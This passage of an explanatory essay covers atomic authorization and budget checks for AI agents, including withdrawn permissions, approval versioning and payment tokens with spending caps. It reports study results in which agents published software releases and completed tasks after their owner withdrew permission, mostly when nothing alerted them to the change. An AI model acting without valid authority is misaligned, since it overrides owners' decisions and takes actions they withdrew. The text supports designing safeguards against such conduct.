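The lock worked because both programs used it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) shows why a shared budget needs the same treatment. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each want to transfer one credit from different accounts. Each transfer is acceptable on its own, and neither changes the account the other uses, so a version test on the accounts allows both, and the team's spending reaches 11 credits. To prevent this, the system that keeps the budget must check it and record the spending in one step.

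An owner can also withdraw permission while everything else stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 that fixed software bugs and published the results. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only whether the code was as expected, it published all 12 unauthorized releases. When it also checked the permission in the same step, it published none, and in 11 of 12 cases the agent released the software to a test site for which it had separate permission.

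The models did not reliably notice the change themselves. In a different set of tasks, when nothing alerted them to a change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 without valid permission and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one without valid permission and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed none.

Santos-Grueiro also shows that checking each fact separately can be misleading. Suppose a document is now at version 8. One approval covers version 7 and is still valid, while another covers version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. Separate checks can find a valid approval and an approval for the current version, even though no valid approval covers that version. The service must therefore test whether a single approval is both valid and for the current version.

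For the plane ticket, the source is the airline's server, which has the current price and the number of seats left, while the page shows only a copy. Some sellers let a program send the price it expects with the purchase. In *You now have to confirm the 'amount' and 'currency'*, Duffel, a company that sells flights to other programs, says it requires the amount so that it and the airline can check the charge. According to Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later*, a payment based on an outdated price fails with an error, and the program should then fetch the latest price.

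This is a freshness test on the price alone. It would refuse $550 as well as $700, but the agent's software can then compare the new price with the user's limit and, if it is low enough, resubmit the purchase at that price. The resubmitted purchase will go through only if the price hasn't changed again.

A payment service can enforce the limit directly. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes a payment token (a temporary substitute for a card number) that specifies a maximum amount, a currency, a seller, a checkout session and an expiry time. A token with a $600 maximum can't cover a $700 charge, whatever the page displayed or the agent clicked.

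Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a similar token, whose maximum the agent sets to the transaction total. Here that would be $500, so a purchase at $550 would fail. A maximum of $600 would allow that purchase, but would also let a dishonest seller charge $600 for a ticket the agent had agreed to buy for $500.

These tests work only if the seller or the payment service offers them. A click on "Buy" doesn't include the price the model saw or the user's limit, so the airline's server has nothing to compare with the amount it is about to charge unless the page's code sends the expected price.
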